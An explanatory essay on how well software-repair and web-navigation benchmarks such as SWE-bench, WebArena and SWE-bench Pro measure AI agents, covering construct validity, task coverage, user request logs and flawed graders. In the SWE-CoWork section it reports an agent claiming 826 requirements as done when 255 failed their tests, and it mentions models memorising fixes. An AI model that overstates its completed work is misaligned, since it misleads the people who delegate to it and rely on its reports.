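# Whether software-repair and web-navigation benchmarks show how AI agents handle open-ended requests

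## What the benchmarks are and what their scores are taken to show

An AI agent is a language model that calls a tool, reads the result, and chooses the next call, repeating this until it finishes a task or runs out of budget. Developers use benchmarks to compare agents. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, each with a check, and the usual score is the pass rate, which is the share of tasks where the agent's work passes the check. Two of the best-known benchmarks, both from 2023, are SWE-bench, which gives an agent a codebase and a bug report, and WebArena, which gives it a web browser and a task.

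A high pass rate on a software-repair or web-navigation benchmark clearly means something, but it is much less clear what someone can conclude from it about an agent they are about to deploy, whose users will ask for many different things in many different ways. To work that out, one has to know what happens in a single test.

A language model alone only produces text. The program that turns it into an agent is called the harness, or in many papers the scaffold, and consists of the prompt, the tools, the loop, and the rules about retries and limits. *SWE-bench Verified*, a methods page from Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks on many models, describes a very simple harness. The prompt covers the bug, the repository, the tools and the token budget. The model gets a command line and two tools for viewing and changing files. It takes one action at a time, and after each one it sees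 the output and a reminder of how many tokens remain. The model works in a closed Linux container without network access, and Epoch AI deletes the project's history from after the bug report because it contains the human fix.

The agent works with a fixed toolset, a few tools that the benchmark's operators chose because they suit one kind of work. The grader, which determines whether the agent passes or fails, may be a set of software tests, a comparison of text strings, a human reviewer or another language model.

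### A SWE-bench task from report to verdict

In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) made tasks from work that programmers had already done on GitHub, a site that hosts open-source projects. Users there report bugs or ask for features in "issues". A developer may answer with a "pull request", a proposed code change that the project's maintainers merge or turn down. The team collected roughly 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the 11,407 that had been merged, resolved an issue, and changed the project's test files. They then ran the tests before and after each change, and kept a task only if the software installed properly and at least one test went from failing to passing. They also removed tasks whose tests called a function or class that the human fix had introduced, since nobody could guess its name from the issue. That left 2,294 tasks. The median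 task has a codebase of just under 1,900 files and a human fix that changes about 15 lines in a single function.

One task comes from Matplotlib, a plotting library. A user reported that `plt.subplots(ncols=2, sharey=1)` raised an error. The function accepted True and False to set whether plots share an axis, but not 1 and 0, which Python otherwise treats as equal to them. The agent gets this report and the whole codebase as it stood just before the fix, but not the tests or the gold patch, which is the human-written code change that originally fixed the issue. It must submit its own patch, a file that lists which lines to remove and which to add.

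The grader installs a clean copy of the old codebase, adds the test files from the original pull request, applies the agent's patch and runs the tests. In the Matplotlib task, the patch must pass all 40 tests. One, called a "fail-to-pass" test, failed before the human fix and passed after it. The other 39, called "pass-to-pass" or regression tests, passed both before and after the human fix, and are included so that an agent cannot fix one thing by breaking another. A test that is missing from the log counts as a failure, and a patch that will not apply, even after an automatic attempt to repair its format, scores zero.

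Claude 2, a 2023 Anthropic model, passed this task, although Jimenez and colleagues gave it the right file instead of having it search for one as an agent would. Its patch added a check for the values 1 and 0, while the gold patch treated anything other than a text string as true or false and removed an old warning. The grader never compares the two patches, so any solution that works can pass. This is a strength of the design, but it also makes the result depend entirely on the tests.

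The benchmark gives no partial credit. Of the 1,078 Claude 2 patches that Jimenez and colleagues classified, 110 resolved the issue. Another 26 passed every fail-to-pass test but broke something else. The pass rate counts these 26 as failures, just like the 471 patches that fixed nothing and broke nothing.

### A WebArena task from errand to verdict

Live websites change without notice and try to block bots, so two agents that visit a month apart do not take the same test. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by hosting its own sites. These are a shop with about 90,000 products, a Reddit-style forum with 127,390 posts, a copy of the software-development site GitLab with 300 repositories, and the management pages of an online store. It also provides a map, a calculator, a scratchpad and an offline Wikipedia. Each site runs from a packaged image, and restarting the image restores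 every post and order to its original state.

One web-navigation task is "Post to ask 'whether I need a car in NYC'". The agent starts logged in as an active member of the forum. At each step it receives the current page's address and content, and a list of open tabs. The content may be given, for instance, as an outline with numbered buttons and links. The agent replies with one of these actions: click, hover, type, press a key, scroll, open a tab, switch tabs, close a tab, go to an address, go back, go forward or stop. To succeed, it has to find the New York forum, open the new-post form, write something suitable and submit it.

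The grader then looks up the newest post, without considering the steps the agent took to create it. It checks that the post's address contains "/f/nyc", which shows that the post went to the right forum, and that the text contains "a car in NYC".

Other errands are checked differently. When the user wants the name of the customer with the most cancellations, the grader compares the agent's answer with a stored one. When the user wants to see the code changes awaiting their review, the grader checks the web address where the agent ended up. When an answer can be worded in many ways, such as a comparison of walking and driving times, a language model (GPT-4 in the original version) judges whether it matches the reference. A few errands are deliberately impossible. For example, an agent asked to find the shop's telephone number should reply "N/A" because the shop doesn't list one.

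Zhou and colleagues wrote 812 tasks from 241 templates, which are sentence patterns with different names filled in, so each template produced about three tasks on average. Tasks from the same template can still differ a good deal. For example, copying one repository takes a few clicks, but copying all of Facebook's repositories means repeating those steps for each one. Five computer science students tried one task from each of 170 templates and completed 78% of the tasks. Half of their failures were slips such as misreading the request or giving only part of the answer.

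Later benchmarks vary these designs:

- SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 SWE-bench tasks that survived a screening by 93 software developers, as OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains; developers have since largely retired it.
- SWE-bench Pro has 1,865 repair tasks from 41 repositories, 18 of them proprietary.
- Terminal-Bench sets jobs for an agent at a command line, 66 of them in version 4.0.
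- WebVoyager has 643 browsing tasks on public websites.
- Online-Mind2Web also sends agents to live websites.

### What people conclude from a score

People make broad claims based on these scores. Jimenez and colleagues called SWE-bench "a faithful mirror of real world coding environments", though they also warned that passing tests does not guarantee reliable code, and that model-written code is often less complete or readable than a person's. In 2024 OpenAI used SWE-bench as one of several tests of whether a model had reached a "Medium" level of risk from acting autonomously. That risk involves much more than fixing bugs in 12 Python projects, and OpenAI added that the benchmark covers only a narrow part of that risk level and needs to be used with other evaluations.

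Benchmark makers often don't state what ability a score is meant to measure. Berndt, Ralph and colleagues (2026), in *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools*, collected nine coding benchmarks from the reports on three recent models: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. They could analyse the founding documents of eight. Only two of the eight named the ability being measured, and the researchers had to infer it from the tasks for the other six. Seven of the eight report a pass rate. A pass rate on repair tasks is evidence that an agent can implement a change but, as Berndt and colleagues point out, not that it can understand requirements, design a system or review someone else's code. The study is preliminary, and one author did the reading with help from a language model. It did not audit how the benchmarks' makers had validated them, and it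 does not call any benchmark invalid.

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, explain that a test can be useful in different ways. An employer may use a block test because it predicts something that matters, even if the employer doesn't care whether workers can manipulate blocks. A test can also be a work sample, a piece of the job itself. But reading a score as a measure of a quality that no single criterion defines requires supporting evidence. Psychologists call such a quality a construct, and "software engineering capability" is one. Construct validity is how well the evidence supports reading the score as a measure of the construct.

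A firm that wants only small bug fixes in well-tested Python projects can treat SWE-bench more or less as a work sample, but reading the same score as "good at software engineering" is a larger claim. Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* that validity is a property of what a score is taken to mean, not of the test itself. We therefore can't judge whether SWE-bench is valid without knowing what someone wants to conclude from its scores.

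Messick named two main threats to validity. Construct underrepresentation means that the test leaves out important parts of the ability, as when a coding benchmark consists only of repairs and includes no design tasks. Construct-irrelevant variance means that scores differ for reasons other than the ability, as when two equally skilled browsing agents get different scores because one harness waits longer for pages to load. Irrelevant influences can raise or lower a score. Messick's example of a raised score is a musician in a sight-reading test who already knows the piece, and a model that saw the fix for a bug during training has much the same advantage.

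Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought this way of thinking to computer science, and they stress that validity is a matter of degree. Four of the kinds of evidence they describe matter most for agents:

- *Content* validity concerns coverage: a browsing benchmark should include the main things people do in a browser, booking travel as well as posting on forums.
- *Convergent* validity is agreement with other good measures of the same ability, so an agent that ranks high on SWE-bench should also rank high when experienced engineers judge its repairs by hand.
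- *Discriminant* validity concerns what the score ought not to follow: if browsing scores tracked how much a model remembers about particular shops, they would partly measure memory.
- *Predictive* validity is success in forecasting something outside the test, such as how many of an agent's patches maintainers go on to merge.

Convergent evidence can mislead when the measures that agree share a flaw. Jacobs and Wallach discuss COMPAS, a program that rates how likely defendants are to reoffend and uses arrests as a stand-in for crimes. Its ratings would probably agree with those of other programs that do the same, and the agreement would hide the shared flaw. Two coding benchmarks that both rely on projects' own tests could agree in the same way.

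External validity is how far a result holds for tasks, users, tools and settings other than those tested. An agent that does well in WebArena's self-hosted shop may not do well in a live one. Messick treated external validity as part of what a score means and called it "a persistent and perennial empirical question", meaning that it has to be tested.

### From one pass to open-ended requests

People who take a benchmark score as a sign that an agent will cope with whatever users ask are making several inferences. From a pass on one task, they infer ability on similar tasks, then ability in the field, and then robustness on open-ended requests. Robustness here means maintaining performance across repeated runs, rewordings, changed tools and unfamiliar kinds of request. *Validation of educational assessments*, a primer on testing people, describes a similar sequence in which a score is taken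 to reflect the performance the examiner saw, then performance across the test's whole domain, and then performance in real life.

Each broader conclusion drawn from the Matplotlib repair needs more evidence. The 40 passing tests show that the agent fixed the bug only if the tests are right. Even a correct fix is poor evidence of skill if the agent remembered it. Showing that the agent can fix similar bugs takes many tasks and repeated runs, because one pass could be luck, or could owe more to a clever harness than to the model. A conclusion about software engineering as a field needs tasks that sample the field, including other languages and kinds of work other than repair. None of this evidence would show whether the agent can recognize a programming problem when the request doesn't identify it as one.

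The central objection to these benchmarks applies to that last case. In *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, Li, Ming and colleagues (2026) argue that existing benchmarks fit the environment and tools to one category of task, while real users don't say which category their request belongs to. They conclude that the scores "may overestimate agent robustness" in ordinary use, and they built a mixed benchmark, General AgentBench, in response.

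In both SWE-bench and WebArena, much of the problem is already settled when the agent starts. In SWE-bench, the harness has opened the right repository and supplied a command line and an editor. In WebArena, the account is logged in and every available action is a browser action. By contrast, suppose a user tells a general assistant that the charts in the monthly report have looked wrong since last week. The fault could lie in the plotting code, the data, a website that supplies the data, or what the user expected to see, and the assistant may have a hundred tools to choose from. Even an agent that is excellent at repairing code could fail to work out which repository to look in, or that it should look in one at all.

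The objection applies more strongly to WebArena than to SWE-bench. SWE-bench grades only the patch, however the agent produced it, so the fixed toolset is part of the harness rather than the tasks. Anyone can run the same tasks with a unified toolset, which combines tools from many domains without indicating which ones a task needs. WebArena's list of actions is part of its environment and harder to separate from it. The objection is also stated only as a possibility. Extra tools might distract an agent or give it a better way to do the job, and only an experiment can show which effect is larger for a given model.

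Each link needs its own evidence, because strength in one does not carry over to the next. A perfect grader would not help answer the question of coverage, and a benchmark with mixed tools would prove little if the agent had memorised the answers.

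## Comparing what a test covers with what users ask for

The first step is to check coverage by writing down the ability someone wants to claim for the agent and seeing whether the tasks test it.

### Naming the ability

Readers often have to work out for themselves what a benchmark covers. Of the eight coding benchmarks that Berndt and colleagues analysed, only DeepSWE and SWE-bench Multilingual name an ability. The researchers labelled SWE-bench Pro "software development capability" because its paper describes the complexity and diversity of real software development. Its tasks require an agent to change a repository as an issue describes until the tests pass, which is narrower than the label suggests.

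Benchmarks with similar names also contain different work. DeepSWE has 113 coding tasks that people wrote from scratch. SWE-Atlas has 124 questions about codebases, 90 test-writing tasks and 70 refactoring tasks, in which the agent tidies code without changing what it does. In Vibe Code Bench, agents build whole web applications. It is the only one of the eight benchmarks without a pass rate, and its score is the average share of user workflows that work in each application. Only DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench appear in the reports on all three models that Berndt and colleagues examined, so those reports contain no common score for how well the three models answer questions about a codebase.

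When a label is vague, readers could instead pick out the tasks that resemble their own work, but the task records often lack the information they need to do so. Berndt and colleagues examined the task records of seven benchmarks and found that four gave the programming language for each task and two gave some indication of difficulty.

This is also common in benchmarks outside coding. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Most of the articles (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, so only about four benchmarks in ten had a definition that the field broadly shares. Of the articles, 53.4% gave any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing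 results.

The benchmarks did worse on coverage, with fewer than 10% using complete real-world tasks. All the tasks in 12.3% of the benchmarks came from whatever data was at hand (convenience sampling), as did some of the tasks in another 27.0%. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that bans calculators and so uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's score on that exam wouldn't predict how it does with larger numbers.

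These percentages are rough. Two reviewers independently coded a sample of 46 articles, and their agreement, corrected for chance, averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Only 5.7% of the benchmarks concerned code generation, and the review period ended before most current agent benchmarks appeared. The review is a reason to check a benchmark's coverage, but it doesn't show how well SWE-bench covers what users ask for, though SWE-bench's tasks do come from real projects.

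### What a merged fix leaves out

SWE-bench's tasks are real, but they are a small and unusual part of what happens on GitHub. Jimenez and colleagues kept about one in 40 of the pull requests they collected. They required a merged fix, to prove that a solution exists, and new tests, to grade solutions with. These filters remove requests that never led to a merged fix and requests whose fix came without new tests.

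SWE-bench includes an issue only if maintainers merged a fix for it. This excludes every issue that they turned down, couldn't reproduce or closed because the user had misunderstood the software. In those cases a good programmer explains, asks or declines. On SWE-bench the right response is always a patch, so the agent never has to judge whether anything should change. WebArena does better here because it includes a few deliberately impossible tasks. SWE-bench also requires the fix to come with tests, which excludes work whose quality is hard to test, such as clearer documentation.

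SWE-bench Verified is even narrower, because OpenAI's screeners removed tasks with unclear descriptions or unreliable tests. This was fair to the agents, since passing a strict test based on a vague report depends partly on guessing what the test's author had in mind. But users often make vague requests, and a score on tasks chosen for clarity is no evidence of how an agent handles those requests.

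Even among requests of one kind, the work can differ a great deal. Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan (2026), in *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice*, compared the reference solutions of 2,487 tasks from five benchmarks. Two of these, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Gym Lite, consist mostly of bug fixes. The other three, FEA-Bench, FeatBench and FeatureBench, consist mostly of new features. The researchers described each solution on three axes:

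- *Spread* is how much of the repository's directory tree the change reaches.
- *Novelty* is the number of added lines divided by all added and removed lines, so a patch that only adds code has a value of 1 and one that replaces ten lines with ten others has a value of 0.5.
- *Centrality* combines how many other modules the affected code imports or serves, how often developers have changed those files in the past 180 days, and how large and complex the affected functions are.

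Every pair of benchmarks differed on at least two axes, and the two bug-fixing benchmarks differed on all three. Differences in how the tasks were built explain part of this, even among the three benchmarks described as testing feature implementation. FEA-Bench uses pull requests that add new components, and supplies the names and descriptions of the functions to write. FeatBench uses only changes that modify existing functions, and does not supply this information. FeatureBench removes at least 100 lines from working software and requires the agent to restore the missing functionality. A team that wants an agent to work out which functions a feature needs would learn little from FEA-Bench and FeatureBench, which usually specify them.

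Shayanfar and colleagues counted two benchmarks as different from a standardised difference of 0.2, which statisticians usually call small. The differences matter because they were related to how well agents performed. Across 14,922 runs by six agents, three built on Claude models and three on Qwen models, the runs that passed tended to involve changes with less spread and lower centrality in both families. Single-file patches dominate SWE-bench Verified, so its pass rate probably overstates how well an agent would serve users who mostly want changes that reach across a codebase. The strongest model in the study was Claude Opus 4.6, and newer models may have narrowed the gap.

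A team can apply the same measurements to its own finished changes to see which benchmark they resemble, but not to a new request, because all three axes describe an existing solution.

### What developers ask for

Measuring how far benchmark tasks are from ordinary requests requires a record of those requests. *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* (Slinko, Golubev and Titov, 2026) uses one from JetBrains, which makes programming software with a built-in coding agent. The study covers 4,782 sessions containing about 14,000 user messages. A language model sorted each message into one of 16 types.

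New features and bug fixes make up 93.8% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, but only 44.8% of the messages in the JetBrains sessions. The other messages included requests to explain code, plan a change, review or refactor something, or run a command. Users also switched between types of request within a session. A session might open with a feature request, turn to a question about how the software behaves now, and end with a request for a review. Opening messages were short, averaging about 31 words, and later ones were even shorter.

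*SWE-chat* (2026), a study of people using coding agents in a chat setting, also found a wide mix of requests. The most common specific request was for help understanding existing code, at 18.2% of prompts, while 12.6% asked for routine jobs such as managing versions and 12.1% asked for new code. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) reports that people have also used coding agents for tasks unrelated to software, including tax preparation and content creation.

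So a repair benchmark leaves out most of the kinds of request these users made. It is less clear how badly it misrepresents the form of their requests. Slinko and colleagues concentrated on the 33% of sessions with three or more user messages, but 50.9% of all sessions had only one, as a SWE-bench task does. The sorting was also imperfect. When three language models classified the same 100 sessions, pairs of them agreed on about 76% of the labels on average, and the researchers had no human labels to check against. An error rate of that size could change the smaller categories considerably, but it is very unlikely to explain the gap between 44.8% and 93.8%.

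### Whether the form of the request changes the score

A gap in coverage matters most if agents do worse on the kinds of requests a test leaves out. Slinko and colleagues tested one such possibility, that agents do better when they get the whole problem in one polished message. They took 700 of the 731 public SWE-bench Pro tasks and had a language model split each description into three consecutive messages. The model had to keep every requirement and add none. They left the repositories and tests unchanged. Four models then attempted both versions three times each in the same harness.

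Splitting the request roughly doubled the cost of a run. It had no consistent effect on the pass rate, which rose for some models and fell for others, by about as much as it varied between repeated runs. The researchers did no significance tests, so they could have missed a small effect. Even so, the result is evidence against the simplest form of the worry.

They also built a score for how closely a benchmark resembles a given group of users. It compares the two on session length, on the mix of request types and on the order in which types follow each other. For each of these they calculate the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common, and subtract it from 1 to get a similarity S. The TaskFlow Alignment Score (TFAS) is the geometric mean of the three similarities, times 100:

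TFAS = 100 × (S_length × S_type × S_order)^(1/3)

Splitting the tasks gave similarities of 0.491, 0.740 and 0.582, for a score of 59.6. Adding questions about the codebase, which the agents answered correctly 70% to 83% of the time, raised the score to 77.8. The original one-message tasks scored 0 because of the choice of target. The target contains only sessions with three or more messages, so one-message tasks have a length similarity of zero, and multiplying the similarities makes the whole score zero.

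The pilot changed how the information arrived, but the agent had all of it by the last message. It therefore did not test what happens when information stays missing. Shayanfar and colleagues cite experiments with vaguer versions of SWE-bench Verified tasks, in which the pass rate depended on what the agent knew and on whether it could ask for clarification. The pilot's messages were also written before the agent started work, so no user reacted to a bad first attempt or changed their mind.

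### When colleagues hold the requirements

*SWE-CoWork* (Xuan et al., 2026) is a harder test in which the agent has to find out what people want. It places the agent in a simulated software company with 26 colleagues, each with their own responsibilities and limited knowledge. The test has 101 assignments in 101 real repositories and 11 programming languages. The agent starts with a brief handoff note and has to collect the requirements from colleagues and workplace records, sort out contradictions, write the code and hand it over.

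In *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (Cornelißen, 2026), the two best of eleven models passed about 63% of the fail-to-pass tests but completed fewer than 8% of the 101 assignments. GPT-6 Astra completed 8, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 7, and no other model completed more than one.

Difficulty working with people does not seem to fully explain why agents fail at open-ended requests. Ordinary benchmarks remove that difficulty by supplying a finished description. Xuan and colleagues did the same for two models, GPT-6 Astra and Seed Evolving, by giving them all the requirements at the start. The share of tests passed rose by about 16 percentage points, to almost 79% for GPT-6 Astra, but the number of completed assignments did not change.

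Missing social context therefore explains part of the shortfall in tests. GPT-6 Astra failed about 37% of them when it lacked the full requirements, and supplying them cut that rate by somewhat less than half. Missing context does not explain why agents so rarely finished an assignment, since the agent with a complete specification still left more than 90 of the 101 unfinished. So few assignments were finished, however, that a modest benefit could have gone undetected.

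The size of the jobs and the grading rule probably account for much of this. According to Cornelißen, the average reference solution adds nearly 3,000 lines of code across 60 files, and an assignment counts as complete only if every test passes. The median human fix in SWE-bench changes about 15 lines. An all-or-nothing rule is much harsher on large jobs. If an assignment had 30 tests and an agent passed each one independently 79% of the time, it would pass all 30 in fewer than one attempt in a thousand. Real failures cluster, so this is only an illustration, but it shows how an agent can improve a lot on individual tests without completing more assignments.

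The transcripts show trouble at several stages. Claude Opus 5.5 sent 93% of its first questions to the right person but obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. Cornelißen reports that it never followed up in 153 of the 450 cases where a colleague asked it to wait. In 56% of the failed tests that the researchers could trace to a requirement, the agent knew the requirement but coded it incorrectly. It also reported 826 requirements as done, of which 255 failed their tests. That last figure would matter most to someone who delegates work, and a pass rate on small repairs doesn't measure it.

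These results depend on simulated colleagues, played by the language model GPT-5.6 Terra. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, classified the agents' behaviour. *CoworkerBench* (2026), which describes another simulated workplace, notes that the colleagues in SWE-CoWork answer questions that supply enough context. Real colleagues may guess what a poor question meant or ignore a good one, so the 64% could be higher or lower in a real office. The result with all requirements supplied is more reliable because it depends much less on how the colleagues behave.

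SWE-CoWork's tasks are far larger than SWE-bench's and come in more languages, so the social setting isn't the only possible reason agents score lower on it. Scores on Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) are hard to interpret for a similar reason. Cognition added task types such as security patches and performance improvements to its coding benchmark to better reflect real work. Claude Opus 5.5's score fell from 54.6% to 45.5%, and that of a model called SWE-2 fell from 50.0% to 23.9%. But Cognition also raised its grading standards, and the reference solutions changed 89% more lines, so these figures don't show how much of the drop came from the broader mix of tasks. They do show that two models less than five points apart on one version of a benchmark can be more than twenty points apart on the next.

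### Realistic for whom?

Slinko and colleagues argue that there is no right mix of requests for a benchmark to adopt, even if repair tasks are unrepresentative. They applied their classification to three public collections of coding sessions and found a different mix in each. One was fairly close to the JetBrains sessions but had more planning. Another consisted largely of short instructions to run things. In the third, from SWE-chat, running commands and planning dominated.

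The third result is odd because SWE-chat found that understanding code was the most common specific request. Slinko and colleagues looked only at longer sessions and used different categories, and either difference could explain the discrepancy. So the mix of requests depends on the users and on how researchers filter and categorize their messages.

They advise benchmark makers to name a target use and measure it. A target specifies a group of users, a product, a rule for which sessions count, and a date, since habits change as products and models do. The benchmark maker collects the users' messages, sorts both the messages and the benchmark's tasks into types, and lists the types that are common in use but missing from the test. If nobody knows how to grade a missing type, as is currently the case for planning and code review, the maker should report the gap. *UserSWE* (2026), for example,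 bases its simulated users on patterns from 20,859 sessions with one company's coding assistant, but it has only 72 tasks, each covering one or two issues.

I think this reply is right, but matching the frequencies in a log has its own problems. People stop asking for things that an agent does badly, so a log partly reflects what earlier agents could do. The most important requests may also be rare. A command that deletes data may matter most even if it is only one message in a thousand, so Slinko and colleagues would test rare but consequential requests separately. Finally, a benchmark maker can choose a target that suits a particular product. Slinko and colleagues recommend publishing the target's distributions with the benchmark, which at least lets others see the choice.

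If no mix of requests is realistic for everyone, then no single pass rate can show that an agent will cope with whatever users ask for. Showing that would require good results on several different targets, including some where the agent has a unified toolset and must work out for itself what kind of task it has.

### Rewriting "65% on SWE-bench Verified"

Suppose a developer announces that an agent scores 65% on SWE-bench Verified, below the best agents of late 2025, which passed more than 70% according to *The End of Code Review* (2026). A buyer may take the score to mean that the agent can do about two thirds of a software engineer's work. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (2026) sensibly recommends that a claim about competence at work be no broader than the evidence for it.

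The first step is to write down what happened. The benchmark has 500 tasks, so 65% is 325 of them. The full statement would go something like this:

In the harness described, the agent wrote patches that passed the selected tests for 325 of 500 GitHub issues. The issues were mostly bug reports from popular open-source Python projects. Developers had screened the descriptions for clarity, and maintainers had already merged a tested fix for each issue, usually changing a single file.

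The second step is to ask how far one can generalise from that. The widest claim that the tasks support is roughly this:

Given the right repository and a clear report of a bug in a mature, well-tested Python project, the agent can often write a small patch that passes the project's tests.

I've written "often" instead of "65% of the time" because the 500 tasks are not a random sample of such bugs. The rate could be quite different on another team's projects, even if those projects are in Python and have good tests. Flawed hidden tests or memorized answers could also make the score itself unreliable, which would weaken the claim further.

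Anything wider needs evidence that the benchmark doesn't contain:

| Wider claim | What is missing |
|---|---|
| The agent fixes bugs in any language | Tasks in other languages |
| The agent handles large changes | Tasks whose solutions reach across many files |
| The agent copes with vague requests | Unclear requests, and someone to ask |
| The agent can review or plan code | Review and planning tasks, with a way to grade them |
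| The agent saves maintainers work | Records of which patches maintainers merge, and how much they have to correct |

Benchmark results are sometimes used to support claims about work the benchmark doesn't test. *The End of Code Review* argues that agents can replace human code review, and calls SWE-bench "the most direct evidence for agent capability". The paper also cites evidence about code review itself, and its argument has to rest on that evidence because SWE-bench has no review tasks.

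A team whose work differs from small Python repairs may find it quicker to build its own test than to keep looking for a benchmark that fits. It could take a few dozen of its own finished changes, restore the code to its state before each one, and give the agent the request exactly as a colleague first wrote it. The requests would be the team's own, though the sample would be small and the grading laborious.

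## Checking the grader in software-repair tests

The tests that grade a patch can reject one that fixes the bug (a false negative) or accept one that doesn't (a false positive). Both errors occur in SWE-bench and the benchmarks modelled on it, largely because their tests come from pull requests that people wrote for another purpose.

### Tests written for someone else's solution

Developers who write tests for a pull request usually know what the finished code looks like. The tests only have to show that this one change works, so they may call its new functions by name or check the exact wording of its error messages. They may also reflect decisions that the contributor and the maintainers reached in a long discussion. An agent on SWE-bench whose patch fails because it used a different name can't ask what the name should be, as a human contributor could.

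In *Position*, Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) argue that such tests encode the original author's choices about which functions exist and how other code calls them. Using the tests to grade other solutions is fair only if the task description leaves the agent no real choice about these things, and bug reports are seldom that specific.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) discusses two examples. The first, pylint-4551, concerns pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of the classes in a Python program. A user complains that pyreverse ignores type hints, which are notes in the code about a variable's intended type. For the code `a: str = None`, the user would like the diagram to show something like `a : String`.

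Suppose an agent finds the code that draws the diagrams, makes it read the hints, and puts the new logic in a function called `read_type_hint`. The diagrams now show the types. Grading then goes like this:

1. The grader adds the test files from the original pull request.
2. Python begins to load one of them. A line near the top imports three functions from pyreverse, and one of the three is `get_annotation`.
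3. The human developer created `get_annotation` as part of the fix. The task description never mentions it, and the agent's code has no function of that name, so Python stops with an import error.
4. None of the tests in that file run, and the grader counts them as failures.

The agent scores zero before any test in the file has checked a diagram. Jimenez and colleagues tried to filter out such tasks when they built SWE-bench, and three developers later reviewed each candidate for SWE-bench Verified, but neither check removed this one.

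In the second example, sympy-18199, the tests cover more than the task. SymPy is a Python library for symbolic mathematics. Its function `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)` looks for whole numbers x such that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. A user reports that it misses the root x = 0 when a is a multiple of p, as in `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)`. Here 0 is a root because 0⁵ and 17*17 both leave remainder 0 when divided by 17.

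An agent can fix this by adding a check for multiples of p. However, the human pull request resolved three issues with the same function, and the task description contains only one. The pull request's summary also mentions support for composite (non-prime) values of p, which is not in the description. The tests cover all three issues, and in OpenAI's runs, models often made the described fix correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

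The SymPy task would be easy to repair by adding the missing issues to the description or deleting their tests. The Pylint task is harder to repair. Naming the function in its description would reveal part of the design, and the alternative is to write new tests that check only the diagrams.

A harness can prevent some false negatives. Epoch AI tells models not to modify the tests. Otherwise, a model might rename a method throughout the project, update the tests to match, and then fail the original tests even though its code is sound. Other false negatives are unrelated to the patch. Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks because they don't run reliably on its machines, for example when a test needs network access. Leaving them out has little effect on the overall score and would change GPT-5 Mini's result on one leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%.

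### How many tasks in SWE-bench Verified are flawed

By early 2026, the best scores on SWE-bench Verified had nearly stopped rising, going from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI investigated whether the models or the tasks caused the remaining failures. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 runs. Another team checked each flaw the engineers reported.

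The reviewers found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required particular implementation details, as in the Pylint task. In 18.8%, they checked for functionality that the description didn't mention, as in the SymPy task. Another 5.1% had assorted problems. OpenAI considered the flawed tasks extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or person.

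OpenAI deliberately picked tasks that a strong model struggled with, so the 59.4% flaw rate can't be assumed for the other 362 tasks. But even if all of those were sound, the 82 flawed tasks would make up about 16% of the benchmark, well above Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5% to 10%.

Epoch AI was confident mainly because maintainers had merged every fix and three people had reviewed every task. The merges are weak evidence about the grader because they show that maintainers accepted the human's code, not that the accompanying tests would accept anyone else's. The reviews are better evidence, since the reviewers examined the tests, but it is hard to notice that a test would reject a solution nobody has written yet. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

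OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores because of these flaws and because it found that models had memorised some of the fixes. It recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

### The same flaws in SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Pro has longer and more varied tasks, but they also come from the history of existing projects. On the 731 public tasks, the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026 OpenAI published an audit of those tasks, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

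An automated filter first checked the instructions, tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed these tasks in two ways. In one, AI agents repeatedly inspected each project, ran its tests and examined how earlier attempts had failed, and a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five software engineers reviewed each task and formed their own view from the description, tests and gold patch before seeing the filter's analysis.

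The agent-assisted review judged 200 of the 731 tasks (27.4%) broken, and the engineers judged 249 (34.1%) broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken and withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro.

The flaws were of four main kinds:

- *Overly strict tests* enforce details that the description doesn't give.
- *Underspecified descriptions* omit requirements that the tests enforce and that an agent couldn't reasonably infer.
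- *Low-coverage tests* check too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete solution can pass.
- *Misleading descriptions* point the agent towards behaviour that the tests reject. The Decoder gives an example from the OpenLibrary project, in which the description calls for one space and the hidden test accepts only two.

Three of these tend to produce false negatives, but low-coverage tests produce false positives. Models can therefore pass some broken tasks, which helps explain how they could pass 80.3% of a benchmark that is about 30% broken. The two reviews differed most on low coverage. The engineers chose it as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with only 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. A missing test is probably harder to notice than an unfair one, because it leaves no failed attempt to investigate.

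Independent reviewers found similar problems. One checked every task and judged 15% to 24% unsolvable, because the issue or the codebase was ambiguous or because the tests required details such as exact class names. Another examined 100 random tasks with help from Claude and found many tests too lenient. In one example, from the forum software NodeBB, the task is to add a way to register with an invitation and no email address, but every registration in the tests includes an email address.

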